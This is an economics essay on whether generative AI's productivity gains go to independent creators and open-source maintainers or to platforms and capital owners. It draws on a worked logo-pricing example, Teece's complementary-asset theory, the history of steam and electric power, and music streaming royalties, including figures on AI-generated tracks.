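# Who Gains from AI: Open-Source Developers and Independent Creators, or the Owners of Capital

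## Where a productivity gain can go

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, images, music or computer code on request. People who use it at work often finish more in an hour than they did before. Economists call more or better output from the same hours of work a productivity gain. The value of that gain may go to the person who does the work, to the customer, to an employer or distributor, or to the companies that own the AI systems and the computers they run on. Economists say that anyone who receives part of that value as income has captured it.

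Two kinds of small producer matter most to the question. An independent creator is a person or very small team who makes and sells software, text, images or music without an employer. A maintainer looks after an open-source project, a program whose code anyone may read and reuse, by reviewing the changes other people propose, fixing faults and publishing new releases, often for no pay. Both work alongside firms that employ people to do similar things. Creators usually reach their buyers through a distribution platform such as an app store, a music streaming service or a freelance marketplace. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic charge for the use of their models, and chip makers such as Nvidia supply the hardware. Investors own shares in many of these firms and receive capital income, which comes from owning things such as shares, machines, data centres and patents rather than from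 working.

Producing more, earning more and buying more cheaply are three different things, though discussions of AI often conflate them. Most of the well-known studies concern the first. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews several, including studies of professional writing and customer support in which AI raised output and the weaker or less experienced workers gained most. It notes that such results do not by themselves show how the surplus is divided between workers, firms and consumers. A writer who finishes a report in half the time has produced more per hour, but whether the writer earns more or the client saves money depends on the price of the report.

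The customer's part of a gain is easy to miss because it doesn't appear as anybody's income. User surplus (economists usually say consumer surplus) is the value that users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it for AI chatbots. They offered each of about 1,900 American users one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random, to give up all such tools for a month. The share who refused at each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve gives the average value, which was $124.50 a month in March 2026. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, that comes to about $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in mid-2025. In the online tracker *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen puts the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion and attributes the latest growth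 to new users, as the value per user fell slightly.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their total with worldwide consumer revenue of about $14.2 billion and conclude that users capture most of the benefit. The revenue figure is a forecast for 2025 and excludes sales to businesses, so the true gap is probably narrower. The survey offers were also hypothetical. Valuations varied widely, with half of the users willing to give up the tools for about $11 a month and 12% refusing even $500. Nearly half of the respondents used the tools for work. For a freelancer, part of this "consumer" surplus may therefore be extra earnings, which would vanish if the price of freelance work fell.

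### One logo, several ways to divide it

A freelance designer charges $500 for a logo that takes 10 hours, or $50 an hour. An AI tool cuts the work to 4 hours. If the price stays at $500, the designer's earnings rise to $125 an hour. But other people can use the same tool, including people who couldn't have made a sellable logo without it. Suppose these new entrants push the price down to $200. The designer then earns $50 an hour again, and the customer saves $300.

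In both outcomes the gain is $300, from six hours saved at $50 an hour. At any price *P* between $200 and $500, the customer receives 500 − *P* and the designer receives *P* − 200. At $350, each would receive $150, and the designer would make $87.50 an hour. Productivity is the same at every price in this range, so we can't tell from productivity who receives the gain.

If the AI tool charges $20 per logo and the price stays at $500, the designer pays the fee and still clears $120 an hour. At a price of $200, the designer clears $45 an hour, less than before the tool existed. Working without the tool would pay even less, since ten hours of handwork for $200 comes to $20 an hour. If designers can earn $50 an hour in some other trade, some will leave, and the price will settle nearer $220, so the customer ends up paying the fee.

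A platform takes a percentage of the price. Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, charges freelancers between 0% and 15% of each contract, and its rival Fiverr takes 20%, according to NerdWallet. The platforms' total share of what buyers spend is higher because they have other revenue too. Fiverr (2026) reported a marketplace take rate of 27.7% for 2025. Upwork (2026) reported $186 million of revenue on $914 million of work sold in the third quarter of 2026, about a fifth. At a 10% commission, a platform earns $50 on a $500 logo but only $20 on a $200 one, so it also loses when prices fall, unless orders rise enough to make up the difference. Marketplaces therefore have a reason to seek bigger jobs, and both firms say they are doing so. Fiverr's active buyers fell by 13.6% in 2025, to 3.1 million, while spending per buyer rose by 13.3%.

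An employer changes the split more than either fee does. Suppose an agency pays the designer $40 an hour and sells the logo for $500. Before AI, wages came to $400, leaving the agency $100 for its other costs and profit. With AI, wages come to $160 and the tool costs $20, leaving the agency $320. The designer now produces two and a half times as many logos for the same hourly wage, and will get a raise only if the agency fears losing them to someone else. The extra $220 per logo goes to the agency's owners as capital income, but they keep it only as long as rival agencies also hold their prices. If competition pushes the price down to $280, the agency is back to $100 and the customer saves $220.

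| Situation | Price | Designer, per hour | Customer saves | AI company | Platform | Agency, before other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI (10 hours) | $500 | $50 | – | – | – | – |
| AI (4 hours), price holds | $500 | $125 | $0 | – | – | – |
| AI, price falls | $200 | $50 | $300 | – | – | – |
| Price holds, tool fee | $500 | $120 | $0 | $20 | – | – |
| Price falls, tool fee | $200 | $45 | $300 | $20 | – | – |
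| Price holds, tool fee and commission | $500 | $107.50 | $0 | $20 | $50 | – |
| Price falls, tool fee and commission | $200 | $40 | $300 | $20 | $20 | – |
| Price holds, tool fee, designer employed | $500 | $40 | $0 | $20 | – | $320 |

All of this assumes a fixed number of logos, but cheaper logos should bring more orders. Again before fees, a designer with a 40-hour week used to sell four logos for a total of $2,000. At $200 and four hours apiece, the designer needs ten orders to fill the week and earn the same amount. If the lower price attracts only six orders, the designer works 24 hours and earns $1,200. If it attracts sixteen, there are 64 hours of work, and the designer can raise the price, hire help or leave the extra orders to others. Income stays the same if orders rise to two and a half times their old level, because customers then spend as much on logos in total as they did before.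 Economists call demand elastic when a price cut raises total spending, and inelastic when it lowers it.

The economist James Bessen argues that automation's effect on jobs depends on demand. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* shows that textiles, steel and cars all added workers through many decades of very fast productivity growth. In *Automation and jobs*, Bessen (2019) uses two centuries of American data to explain the pattern. At first people wanted far more cloth or steel than they could afford, so orders rose sharply as prices fell. Later they had about as much as they wanted, and productivity gains began to reduce employment. In a summary for VoxEU, Bessen concludes that industries with a lot of unmet demand are likely to see employment rise. Employment in logo design could go either way, because many small businesses that would never pay $500 for a logo might pay $200, but few need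 a second one. In any case, Bessen counts jobs rather than pay. More orders could employ twice as many designers at $50 an hour without raising their hourly pay.

### Easy copying and complementary assets

The prices in the logo example are assumptions. In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), David Teece, an economist at the business school of the University of California, Berkeley, gives an account of when a producer can hold a price and who profits when it cannot. He asks why firms that invent something so often earn little from it while customers, imitators and others in the industry do well.

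The argument starts with how easily rivals can copy a product. Coca-Cola has kept its formula secret, but nobody could do the same with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving planning problems, because anyone who reads it can use it. Patents help less than people suppose, since rivals can often invent around them at modest cost. When copying is hard, the innovator has time to find factories, distributors and other resources, and keeps most of the profit. Otherwise, imitators arrive and the competition shifts to price.

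Where the gain goes then depends on the complementary asset, something scarce that a producer needs in order to earn from a product, such as a brand, a sales force, an audience or computing power. Some things a producer needs are not scarce. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the article, Teece gives the example of factories for running shoes, which use general-purpose equipment. He calls such assets generic, and they give their owners no power over anyone else. Other assets are specialised, meaning that the product depends on them or they depend on the product, and nobody can quickly build more of them. When many firms can make the product and only a few control the specialised asset, those few can charge for access. Teece writes that if one owner had a complete monopoly over the asset, all of the profit could go to that owner.

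The British company EMI is the standard example. EMI invented the CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays, and brought it to the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing to run such a complex machine, and EMI could provide neither. Competitors could take the scanner apart and copy its main features. General Electric and a firm called Technicare already had the sales staff, service networks and reputation with hospitals, and by 1978 EMI had lost its lead. The next year its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the failing scanner business led to EMI's takeover. EMI's lack of complementary assets may not fully explain its failure, since new federal rules on hospital spending had also shrunk the market in 1977. The small computer makers of the 1980s are a closer parallel to today's independent creators.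 Teece quotes someone in the industry who complained that many of them could not get shelf space, and that the profit and power lay at the point of distribution.

In the logo example, the AI tool is what the theory calls a generic asset. *Going Headless?* (2026), which applies Teece's scheme to AI firms, points out that anyone can rent such assets, so they confer no particular advantage. The tool alone therefore cannot keep the price at $500, but a list of clients who trust the designer might, and so might a deep knowledge of one industry's taste. The designer owns both of those assets, while a high position in a marketplace's search results belongs, in effect, to the marketplace. The theory does not favour large firms as such (EMI was a large firm), but large firms more often own the scarce asset.

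The original article's reasoning may not fit this case exactly. *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (Teece, 2018) notes that the original dealt with new products and left out process improvements and creative output, and a quicker way of drawing logos involves both. The 2018 article does extend the reasoning to open-source software, where those who build on code that everyone can use must earn their money from the complements they assemble around it. It also gives a reason to doubt that AI companies will take everything, which is that the pioneers of general-purpose technologies, those that change production across most of the economy as steam power and electricity did, typically keep only a tiny fraction of the value they create.

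### Two expectations

One expectation is that cheap tools and open licences spread the gains. An open-source licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute a program's code, and copyleft licences add that redistributed changes must carry the same terms. Davis (2026), in *Will the AI revolution be democratized?*, makes the hopeful case. Volunteers did most of the work on Linux, an operating system under a copyleft licence, and it now runs on most of the world's web servers. With an AI system that writes code to order, Davis suggests, plumbers, coffee shop owners and accountants could make their own software and stay self-employed. (Davis describes copyleft as a guarantee that software stays free of charge. In fact the licences permit charging; what they protect is everyone's right to use, alter and share the code.)

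In the strongest version of the argument that small producers gain, cheap tools let anyone enter a trade, and open licences stop any one firm from taking exclusive control of the code that everyone builds on. New entrants would then reduce profits at every level, including those of AI companies, which compete with one another and with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. The gain would pass to customers, including small producers, who use software, design and AI themselves. History gives this argument some support. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports that the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the postwar American economy captured about 2.2% of the total surplus from their innovations, though the estimate does not show that the rest reached small producers.

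The opposing view is that the gains will go to the owners of whatever stays scarce, such as computing power, audiences, distribution and trusted names. If everyone has the tool, nobody can charge extra for having it, and the price of whatever it makes falls towards the cost of making it. Open licences speed this up by giving the owners of scarce assets free code to combine with them. The most extreme version of this view is that the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, will fall as AI takes over most jobs. Davis also gives some evidence against the hopeful case, noting that seven technology companies make up a third of the value of the S&P 500 index of large American firms, up from 12.5% in 2016, and that even Anthropic depends on investment and cloud contracts from Google and Amazon. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites research in which AI-powered growth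 is concentrated among larger firms.

However, share prices are weak evidence of capture because they reflect what investors expect. Nordhaus calculated that if technology firms had captured 90% of the surplus from their faster productivity growth, their value would have risen by about $6 trillion, close to what the market actually added between 1995 and 2000. The historical share is 2.2%, so investors appear to have made a very large mistake.

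The two expectations can both be partly right. In the seventh row of the table, the customer saves $300, the AI company and the platform both collect their fees, and the designer earns less per hour than before. The customer's saving fits the view that the gain spreads, and the fees fit the view that it becomes concentrated, so the disagreement is really about the producer's income.

To find out where the gain went in an actual trade, whether a nineteenth-century workshop or a software project today, one has to know who produced more, whose pay rose and what was scarce. Output is the easiest to find and the least informative. Pay has to mean hourly income after tool fees and commissions, because sales can grow while hourly income shrinks. A rough test for scarcity is to ask what a producer in the trade could not rent at the same price as everyone else. If the producer already owns it, as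 with a loyal clientele, the price of a logo has a chance of staying near $500. If a platform or an AI company owns it, the producer's hourly pay is likely to stay the same or fall, no matter how many logos are produced.

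## Steam engines, electric motors and the small workshop

Steam power cost a small manufacturer more per unit than it cost a large one. Reichardt (2025), in *Scale-Biased Technical Change and Inequality*, works out the costs from engineers' reports of the time. An average American steam engine with its boiler cost about $5,331 in 1874, more than thirteen times the yearly wage of an unskilled factory worker. A 50-horsepower engine also needed an engineer, a fireman, oil and repairs, which together cost three or four times that wage each year, not counting coal. A smaller engine saved less than its size would suggest, because a 10-horsepower engine burned more than twice as much coal per unit of power as a 100-horsepower one.

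*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how power usually reached the machines. One engine turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to rows of machines below. The shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine failed, the whole factory could stop. These losses were too great for a master with three looms, though a mill with hundreds could bear them. Some small firms rented space in a large building, with a share of the power from its shafts, which made them dependent on a landlord who had already paid for an engine.

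Steam made factories larger. Reichardt compares American states with good and poor access to coal and estimates that 1% more steam power per worker made the average establishment about 1.1% larger between 1860 and 1890. Industries that used little power showed no such effect, which makes it less likely that states with good access to coal grew faster for other reasons. Profits per establishment also rose relative to the average wage. In the Netherlands, wealth became more concentrated where steam spread, according to inheritance tax records. Inequality rose sharply in the textile city of Enschede, but the rise disappears when Reichardt leaves out the textile entrepreneurs and their spouses, so the gain there went to the mill owners.

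### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels, whose family part-owned a cotton mill in Manchester, wrote in 1845 that English industrialists were growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, tests that description against modern estimates of British output and wages. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46%, while the real wage, meaning what a wage could buy, rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Allen's yearly growth rates show when the gap opened:

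| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wage, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Profits rose from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to more than 40% in the middle of the nineteenth. The labour share fell from about 60% to about 50% and did not fully recover until around 1900. The annual return on capital rose from about 10% to more than 20%.

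Allen's explanation depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour in production. He puts it at about 0.2 for Britain in 1810, which is very low. New techniques raised what each worker could produce, but only if somebody also paid for the machines and for the houses and streets of the growing towns. Capital therefore became scarce and its owners earned more. Workers on average saved nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, so higher profits paid for more investment. By mid-century the capital stock had caught up, and wages began to rise with productivity. In a simulation without population growth, the pause in wage growth disappears because the country has fewer additional workers to equip.

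Allen's figures do not show how small producers fared against large ones. Most capital income before 1860 was the net income of unincorporated businesses, after a deduction for the owner's own labour, so a master with a prosperous workshop counts as a capitalist. The figures also do not isolate the effect of steam, since the pause began with spinning machines and new ways of making iron, and much of the investment went into towns.

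The economic historian Gregory Clark disputes the wage series Allen uses. He argues that wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen's source suggests, which would make workers the main winners. Because Allen calculates profits as whatever remains of national income after wages and land rents, an error in wages also causes an opposite error in profits. Allen replies that Clark's price index improves some components and worsens others, and that an index combining the best of both is much closer to the older one. Even with Clark's wages, Allen finds a pause, though a milder one.

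Another economic historian, Nicholas Crafts, accepts that output per worker grew faster than what wages could buy, but finds that labour's share of income changed little. Both can be true if the things workers made became cheaper relative to the things they bought. If cloth became cheaper relative to bread, for example, a mill owner could pay out the same fraction of revenue in wages while his weavers could afford hardly any more bread. Allen anticipated part of this objection by recalculating in current prices, and found that labour's share fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841, about half the fall in his main figures. The stagnation of living standards is therefore better established than the doubling of the profit share.

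### Power in small amounts

The German engineer Franz Reuleaux thought engineers could undo some of the damage. In *The Kinematics of Machinery*, first published in German in 1875, he argued that a weaver could own a loom but not a steam engine, and that the need for power was driving weavers into factories. He argued that cheap small engines, running on gas or hot air, would let them work at home or in their own workshops again.

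Peter Kropotkin, a Russian geographer and anarchist, defended the small workshop in *Fields, Factories and Workshops* (1899). He collected examples of small industries that had survived across Europe, and he hoped to see them combined with farming in villages supplied with electric power. He doubted that large firms succeeded mainly because of better technique. He thought that many had grown in order to control markets, and that their advantage lay in buying materials and selling goods on better terms. If he was right, a small workshop with a cheap motor would still be at a disadvantage in buying and selling.

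Electric motors came close to what Reuleaux had wanted. In 1885 the American inventor Frank Sprague introduced reliable ones for the Edison company's circuits, and within two years American firms were running 250 of them, in sizes from half a horsepower to 15. An engineer quoted by Reichardt observed in 1891 that an eight-horsepower motor might be only slightly less efficient than one a hundred times as powerful. A manufacturer who bought electricity from a power company also had almost no fixed costs. For a 50-horsepower motor they came to about 2% of an unskilled worker's yearly wage, compared with three or four years' wages for steam. Nearly all the expense was electricity, so a small user paid little more per unit of power than a large one. People now pay for AI in a similar way, by subscription or by use.

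Power companies had their own reasons to seek small customers. Edison's generators lit lamps in the evening and had spare capacity that motors could use during the day. In 1905 Detroit Edison began lending motors to manufacturers and installing them for free. According to Devine, utilities brought electricity to many small manufacturers for the first time, and in some cases these customers accounted for most of the growth in demand.

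Purchased electricity made factories smaller, the opposite of steam's effect. Reichardt estimates that a 1% increase in purchased electricity per worker made the average American establishment about 0.4% smaller between 1900 and 1939. The estimate comes from comparing states with more and less hydroelectric potential, where establishment sizes had followed similar trends before electric motors arrived. In Dutch towns that relied on purchased electricity, the share of wealth held by the richest 1% fell relative to other towns. These results concern how manufacturers obtained power more than the motor itself. Many large plants also used electric motors but powered them with their own steam-driven generators, and Reichardt counts those plants as steam users.

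### Why large factories gained as well

At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In some textile mills a single motor drove more than a thousand looms. During the 1890s some firms began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, so they could switch off a group that had no work. Later, firms fitted a motor to every machine and removed the shafts, but this became the usual practice only after the First World War.

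Electric motors saved little on power, because driving the machinery accounted for less than a tenth of production costs, and probably nearer a twentieth. Manufacturers gained far more from redesigning the factory. Once machines no longer had to stand under a shaft, managers could place them in the order of the work, so that materials did not double back. Overhead cranes could run where belts had been, the light improved, and a fault stopped one machine instead of a whole room. In reports summarised by an American engineering professor in 1901, manufacturers often put the increase in output at 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. These figures are probably high, because they came from enthusiastic early adopters.

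In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used this history to explain why computers had not yet produced a visible rise in productivity. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) supports the argument with figures. For about three decades, American manufacturers increased their output from a given amount of labour and capital by less than 1% a year. The rate then rose above 5% between 1919 and 1929, and nearly every branch of manufacturing shared in the acceleration. Electric motors supplied under 5% of the power for driving machinery in 1899 and more than half by 1919. But owners of a sound steam-age factory had little reason to scrap it, and attaching a motor to the old shafts brought only part of the benefit. Productivity surged when electricity had become cheaper and firms were building new plants around it.

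Workers' pay also rose. In the early 1920s the hourly industrial wage, relative to prices in general, was 50% to 70% higher than ten years earlier. David and Wright attribute this mainly to the end of mass immigration from Europe, first because of war and then because of legislation, and treat it as largely independent of electrification. Employers had to pay more once they could no longer count on a million new arrivals a year.

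*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) compares individual cotton mills in North Carolina before and after they adopted electricity, using data from 1905 to 1926. Output per worker rose by about 10% relative to mills that had not switched. Pay rose by about 4.5% for the best-paid men and 3.5% for the best-paid women, while the lowest-paid workers got no increase. In other industries, electrified factories paid 16% more on average but produced over 30% more per worker, and the share of output that went to wages was about 4% lower. But well-run firms may have electrified sooner, which could explain these differences. When Damron follows 1,140 of these plants from 1915 to 1920, the differences shrink, and the difference in the wage share is no longer statistically significant.

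### Small factories in Japan

In Japan, electrification came before many small manufacturers had mechanised. The economist Ryoshin Minami studied the change in *The Power Revolution in the Industrialization of Japan*, which David and Wright summarise. Steam had been too expensive for the many small weaving establishments. Electric motors let them move from hand looms to power looms, while large mills, which already had engines, used motors to cut costs and improve quality. Minami estimates that in 1910 and 1926 weaving factories with electric motors earned higher rates of profit than those with steam or petroleum engines, and that the advantage was about the same for small and large factories.

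Match-making was a harder test. After a Swedish match trust was formed in 1921, Japanese producers lost their foreign markets, and two large new companies tried to dominate the home market. They failed because the small factories bought German match-making machines that ran profitably on small motors. The motors did not win back the export trade, which fits Kropotkin's view that selling was a separate difficulty. The higher profits went first to the small factories' owners, and Minami's profit figures do not show how much reached their workers.

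### What decided the outcome

Small producers did best where they could buy power in small amounts and reach a market, as Japanese match-makers could. In North Carolina, many lacked both power and money. Damron finds that factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify, and that this advantage vanished at greater distances because transmission lines did not reach large parts of the state. Corporations electrified much more often than individual owners and partnerships, mainly because they had more capital. A motor was cheap, but wiring and rearranging a factory was expensive, and mills that had switched completely were much more productive than those that had switched only partly. Detroit Edison reduced the cost of switching by lending motors and engineers.

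*100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2022) finds that the largest 1% of American corporations have increased their share of assets and sales over the past century, and that before the 1970s the increase was strongest in manufacturing and mining. This is compatible with a shift to smaller factories, because Reichardt counts establishments and Kwon and colleagues count companies. A company can own many plants, and cheap power gave it no reason to sell them. Brands, finance and sales networks could still favour large companies after steam engines no longer favoured large factories.

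AI tools resemble bought electricity in that one person can pay for a small amount without owning the equipment that produces it. The long delay before the 1920s is also a reason to be cautious about early measurements of AI's effect on output or incomes, since firms may still be adding AI to old ways of working, as factories once attached electric motors to their old shafts.

The comparison fails because motors and AI tools replace different things. A motor replaced muscle, water or steam, and the weaver's skill stayed in demand. An AI tool does part of the skilled work itself, so it can bring in new competitors, as in the logo example, or let customers manage without the producer. Electricity companies also had no interest in weaving cloth or making matches, whereas an AI company can sell directly to the designer's clients.

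Small factories were also protected because they made physical goods. A match company that wanted to supply all of Japan had to build the factories and ship the matches, which left room for other producers in the meantime. Small software developers and musicians lack this protection, because a popular program or song can reach every customer at almost no extra cost.

Independent creators can redesign their work more easily than the old mills could, because they have no building full of shafts to write off and can change their methods in a week. But they may also gain less from doing so. Much of the improvement in the electrified factory came from moving materials more smoothly between many machines and workers, and a person working alone has few such handovers to improve.

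## Music: cheap recording, streaming and AI-generated tracks

Recorded music became very cheap to make and distribute well before generative AI. Record labels used to spend about $1 million on a new artist's album, which covered the studio, the video, radio promotion and shipping discs. By the 2010s, a musician could make a passable recording with a cheap microphone and a computer, and put a song on Apple's iTunes store for about $10, according to *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age of Music* (Waldfogel, 2017). Because online services log every sale and play, music is also the best-measured case of what happens to incomes when almost anyone can produce work and distribute it.

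### Superstars and the long tail

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen gave a reason to expect the gains to go to a few performers. He pointed out that hearing several mediocre singers is a poor substitute for hearing one good one, and that a recording lets one singer reach millions of people at little extra cost. Small differences in talent therefore become large differences in income.

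In Rosen's model, listeners spend time as well as money, so a singer of quality *z* can charge *vz* − *s*, where *v* is what listeners will pay for a unit of quality and *s* is the value of their time. If *v* is $1 and *s* is $5, a singer of quality 10 can charge $5, and a singer of quality 11, who is 10% better, can charge $6, which is 20% more. The better singer also finds it worthwhile to serve more people. If the cost of reaching an audience rises with the square of its size, as it might in concert halls, the better singer serves 20% more listeners and earns 44% more. If copies are cheap and the cost rises only with the audience's size to the power of 1.1, the better singer serves about six times as many listeners and earns more than seven times as much.

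In *Stardom and Talent*, Adler (2005) argues that stars need not be more talented than their rivals. People enjoy an artist more when they know the work and can talk about it with others, so a musician who is lucky early on can pull far ahead of equally good rivals. On this account, cheap copying concentrates income even when musicians are equally talented.

In *The Long Tail* (2004), Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired* magazine, made the more hopeful prediction that obscure titles together could make a bigger market than the hits. A record shop had to sell about two copies of a CD a year to cover the rent on the CD's shelf space, so it stocked only what enough local people would buy. An online service had no such limit. Rhapsody, an early subscription service, offered 735,000 tracks, and subscribers played each of the top 400,000 at least once a month. But Anderson's successful examples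 were mostly companies such as Amazon, Netflix and eBay, which earn a little from each of a great many titles or sellers. Musicians can't make a business out of tracks that each get a few plays a month, even if a service with 400,000 such tracks can.

Elberse's *Should You Invest in the Long Tail?* (2008) tested the prediction on data from Rhapsody. Over three months in 2006, the most popular 10% of tracks received 78% of plays, and the top 1% received 32%. In sales data for 3,300 artists, independent musicians gained some share among the least popular titles but lost share to the major labels' stars among the more popular ones. Elberse also notes that 1% of a million tracks is still 10,000, about as much music as a typical Wal-Mart stocked. Marginal Revolution's *Has “The Long Tail” been refuted?* (2008) suggests that hits and obscure titles may both have grown at the expense of moderately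 popular ones.

Today's figures can be read in the same two ways. Luminate's *2025 Year-End Music Report* (2026) counts 253 million tracks on streaming services. About 554,000 of them, or 0.2%, had more than a million plays in 2025, and these received over half of all listening. Listening is far more concentrated than it was on Rhapsody, but 554,000 is more than half the number of tracks Rhapsody had in total. Nearly half of the 253 million had ten plays or fewer, and adding another hundred million unheard tracks would make listening look even more concentrated without changing what anyone listens to. The number of musicians who earn a given amount is a more useful measure.

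### What listeners gained

Waldfogel's evidence is mostly about listeners. In one database, the number of new songs rose from about 50,000 in 1988 to almost 350,000 in 2007. Waldfogel judged the quality of each year's releases by their airplay and sales, after adjusting for people losing interest in music as it ages. By both measures, music released after 1999 did better than music from the 1990s. An index built from critics' best-album lists stayed flat.

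Waldfogel's explanation is that nobody can reliably predict a hit. Only about 5% to 10% of new creative products earn back their costs. When releasing a song becomes cheap, musicians can put out work that the labels would have turned down, and some of it becomes very popular. He and a co-author estimate that a tripling in new releases therefore brought about 20 times the benefit it would have if the additional songs had all been as unpopular as the labels expected.

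Waldfogel (2015), in *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products*, finds that independent labels' share of the top-selling albums rose from about 12% to 35% between 2000 and 2010, and that sales became less concentrated in the top albums. The second finding seems to contradict Elberse, but her music sales data cover little more than two years and include single tracks, whose sales were more concentrated than those of albums on disc.

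Musicians did not necessarily earn more as a result. American revenue from recorded music fell by more than half after 1999, mainly because of piracy. Independents earned a larger share of a much smaller total and had to divide it among many more releases. Listeners had more good music and paid less for it.

### What Spotify pays

Subscription streaming brought much of the money back. Spotify (2026), the largest service, reports paying the music industry more than $11 billion in 2025, about half of it for independent artists and labels. Music Business Worldwide's *80 artists generated $10M+ each from Spotify last year* (2026) lists how many artists reached each level of royalties. The last column compares the 2025 figures with the roughly 13 million people who have uploaded at least one track.

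| Royalties generated in a year | Artists, 2017 | Artists, 2025 | Share of all uploaders, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1,000 | 91,200 | 303,200 | 2.3% |
| Over $10,000 | 23,400 | 81,100 | 0.62% |
| Over $100,000 | 4,300 | 13,800 | 0.11% |
| Over $1 million | 460 | 1,540 | 0.012% |
| Over $5 million | 50 | 230 | 0.002% |
| Over $10 million | 10 | 80 | 0.0006% |

Spotify publishes the number of artists at each earnings level but not how much they received in total. The 13,800 artists above $100,000 are about one in every thousand uploaders. Even if each had earned only the minimum for their level, they would have generated $4.1 billion, or 37% of all royalties, so their real share must be higher.

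Most uploaders are not trying to make a living, and nearly 8 million of them have released fewer than ten songs. Spotify estimates there are about 250,000 professional or aspiring professional artists, almost a third of whom generated more than $10,000. But it counts only artists who already have a regular audience or list concerts, so the estimate leaves out many people who tried to build a career and failed.

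Spotify also emphasises that the artist ranked 100,000th generated more than $7,300 in 2025, compared with about $350 in 2015. Spotify's *The Takeaways* adds that over the past five years royalties at this rank grew more than three times as fast as at rank ten. But more people now upload music, so the 100,000th place is closer to the top than it used to be, and is well within the top 1% of uploaders.

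Critics draw different conclusions from the same data. Infinite Catalog's *Louder & Clearer 2026* (2026), by a company that handles royalties for independent labels, divides Spotify's total payments by the number of artists earning more than $1,000 a year. The average fell 3.7%, from $37,657 in 2022 to $36,280 in 2025, or about 12% after inflation. This is weak evidence that individual musicians lost money. If thousands of artists go from $900 to $1,100 a year, they are better off, but the average falls because they are now counted.

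Infinite Catalog's stronger point is that smaller artists' share of the money has fallen since 2022. It estimates that artists earning less than $1 million received over $1 billion less in 2025 than they would have under the 2022 split, and that most of this went to the top 80. Smaller artists regained some of their share in 2025, and the company thinks the most likely reason is that Spotify removed 75 million spam tracks.

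Artists also don't receive all the royalties they "generate", because labels, distributors and publishers take their shares first. AEPO-ARTIS's *Spotify’s Loud but not so Clear* (2025), from a group of European performers' organisations, cites a study in which 10.6% of the money reached recording artists. At that rate an artist would have to generate almost $50,000 to receive $5,000. Session musicians receive nothing from streams. But the 10.6% is an average, and musicians who release their own music keep a much larger share. More than a third of the artists who generate more than $10,000 release their own music or started out that way.

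More musicians now earn something from recordings, including many without a major label, but only a tiny fraction of those who try earn a living from them. Nobody in this dispute has figures for working hours or recording costs, so it's impossible to say whether a typical musician now earns more per hour.

### Dividing a fixed pool

Most streaming services pay pro rata. They put part of their revenue into a pool and divide it by share of plays, so an artist with 1% of the plays generates 1% of the pool. If the pool for one month is $1 million and subscribers play 250 million tracks, each play is worth 0.4 cents, and a band with a million plays generates $4,000.

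Now suppose that AI tracks account for 2% of all plays. If bots add those plays to the existing ones, the total rises to about 255 million and the band's royalties fall to $3,920. If real people listen to AI tracks instead of human ones, each play is still worth 0.4 cents, but the average band has 2% fewer plays and also ends up with $3,920. In the bot case, if the service identifies 85% of the AI plays as fraudulent and excludes them, the band loses only about $12 instead of $80.

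Because the pool is fixed, musicians as a group also don't earn more by producing more. In the logo example, lower prices could bring in more orders, but a Spotify subscriber pays the same monthly fee whether the catalogue has 200 million tracks or 253 million. A musician who uses AI to release ten times as many songs may get more plays, but mostly at the expense of other musicians, unless the additional music attracts new subscribers or persuades existing ones to accept a higher price.

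The flood of uploads has also led streaming services to change how they pay small producers. Since early 2024 Spotify has paid nothing for a track with fewer than 1,000 plays in twelve months, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* (2026). Spotify said at the time that 99.5% of plays went to tracks above that threshold. At 0.4 cents a play, a musician loses at most about $4 a year per track. However, 88% of all tracks have 1,000 plays or fewer, and the money withheld from them goes to more popular artists. Deezer, a smaller French service, counts plays double for artists with at least 1,000 plays a month from 500 different listeners. Believe, which owns the distributor TuneCore, objects that such rules take money from rising artists and give it to established ones.

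### Many tracks, few listeners

Deezer has published the most detailed figures on AI music because it built a tool to detect such tracks. In January 2025 it was receiving about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. By July 2026 the number was nearly 90,000, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Yet in April, The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) reported that these tracks made up only 1% to 3% of plays.

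Deezer (2026) classified up to 85% of the plays on AI tracks in 2025 as fraudulent and excluded them from its royalty calculations. If 85% of the 1% to 3% of plays that go to AI tracks are fraudulent, people chose to listen to AI music in only about 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays. Fraud also helps to explain why people upload thousands of songs that few want to hear. Someone running bots can spread the plays across many tracks so that none looks suspicious, and AI makes those tracks almost free to produce.

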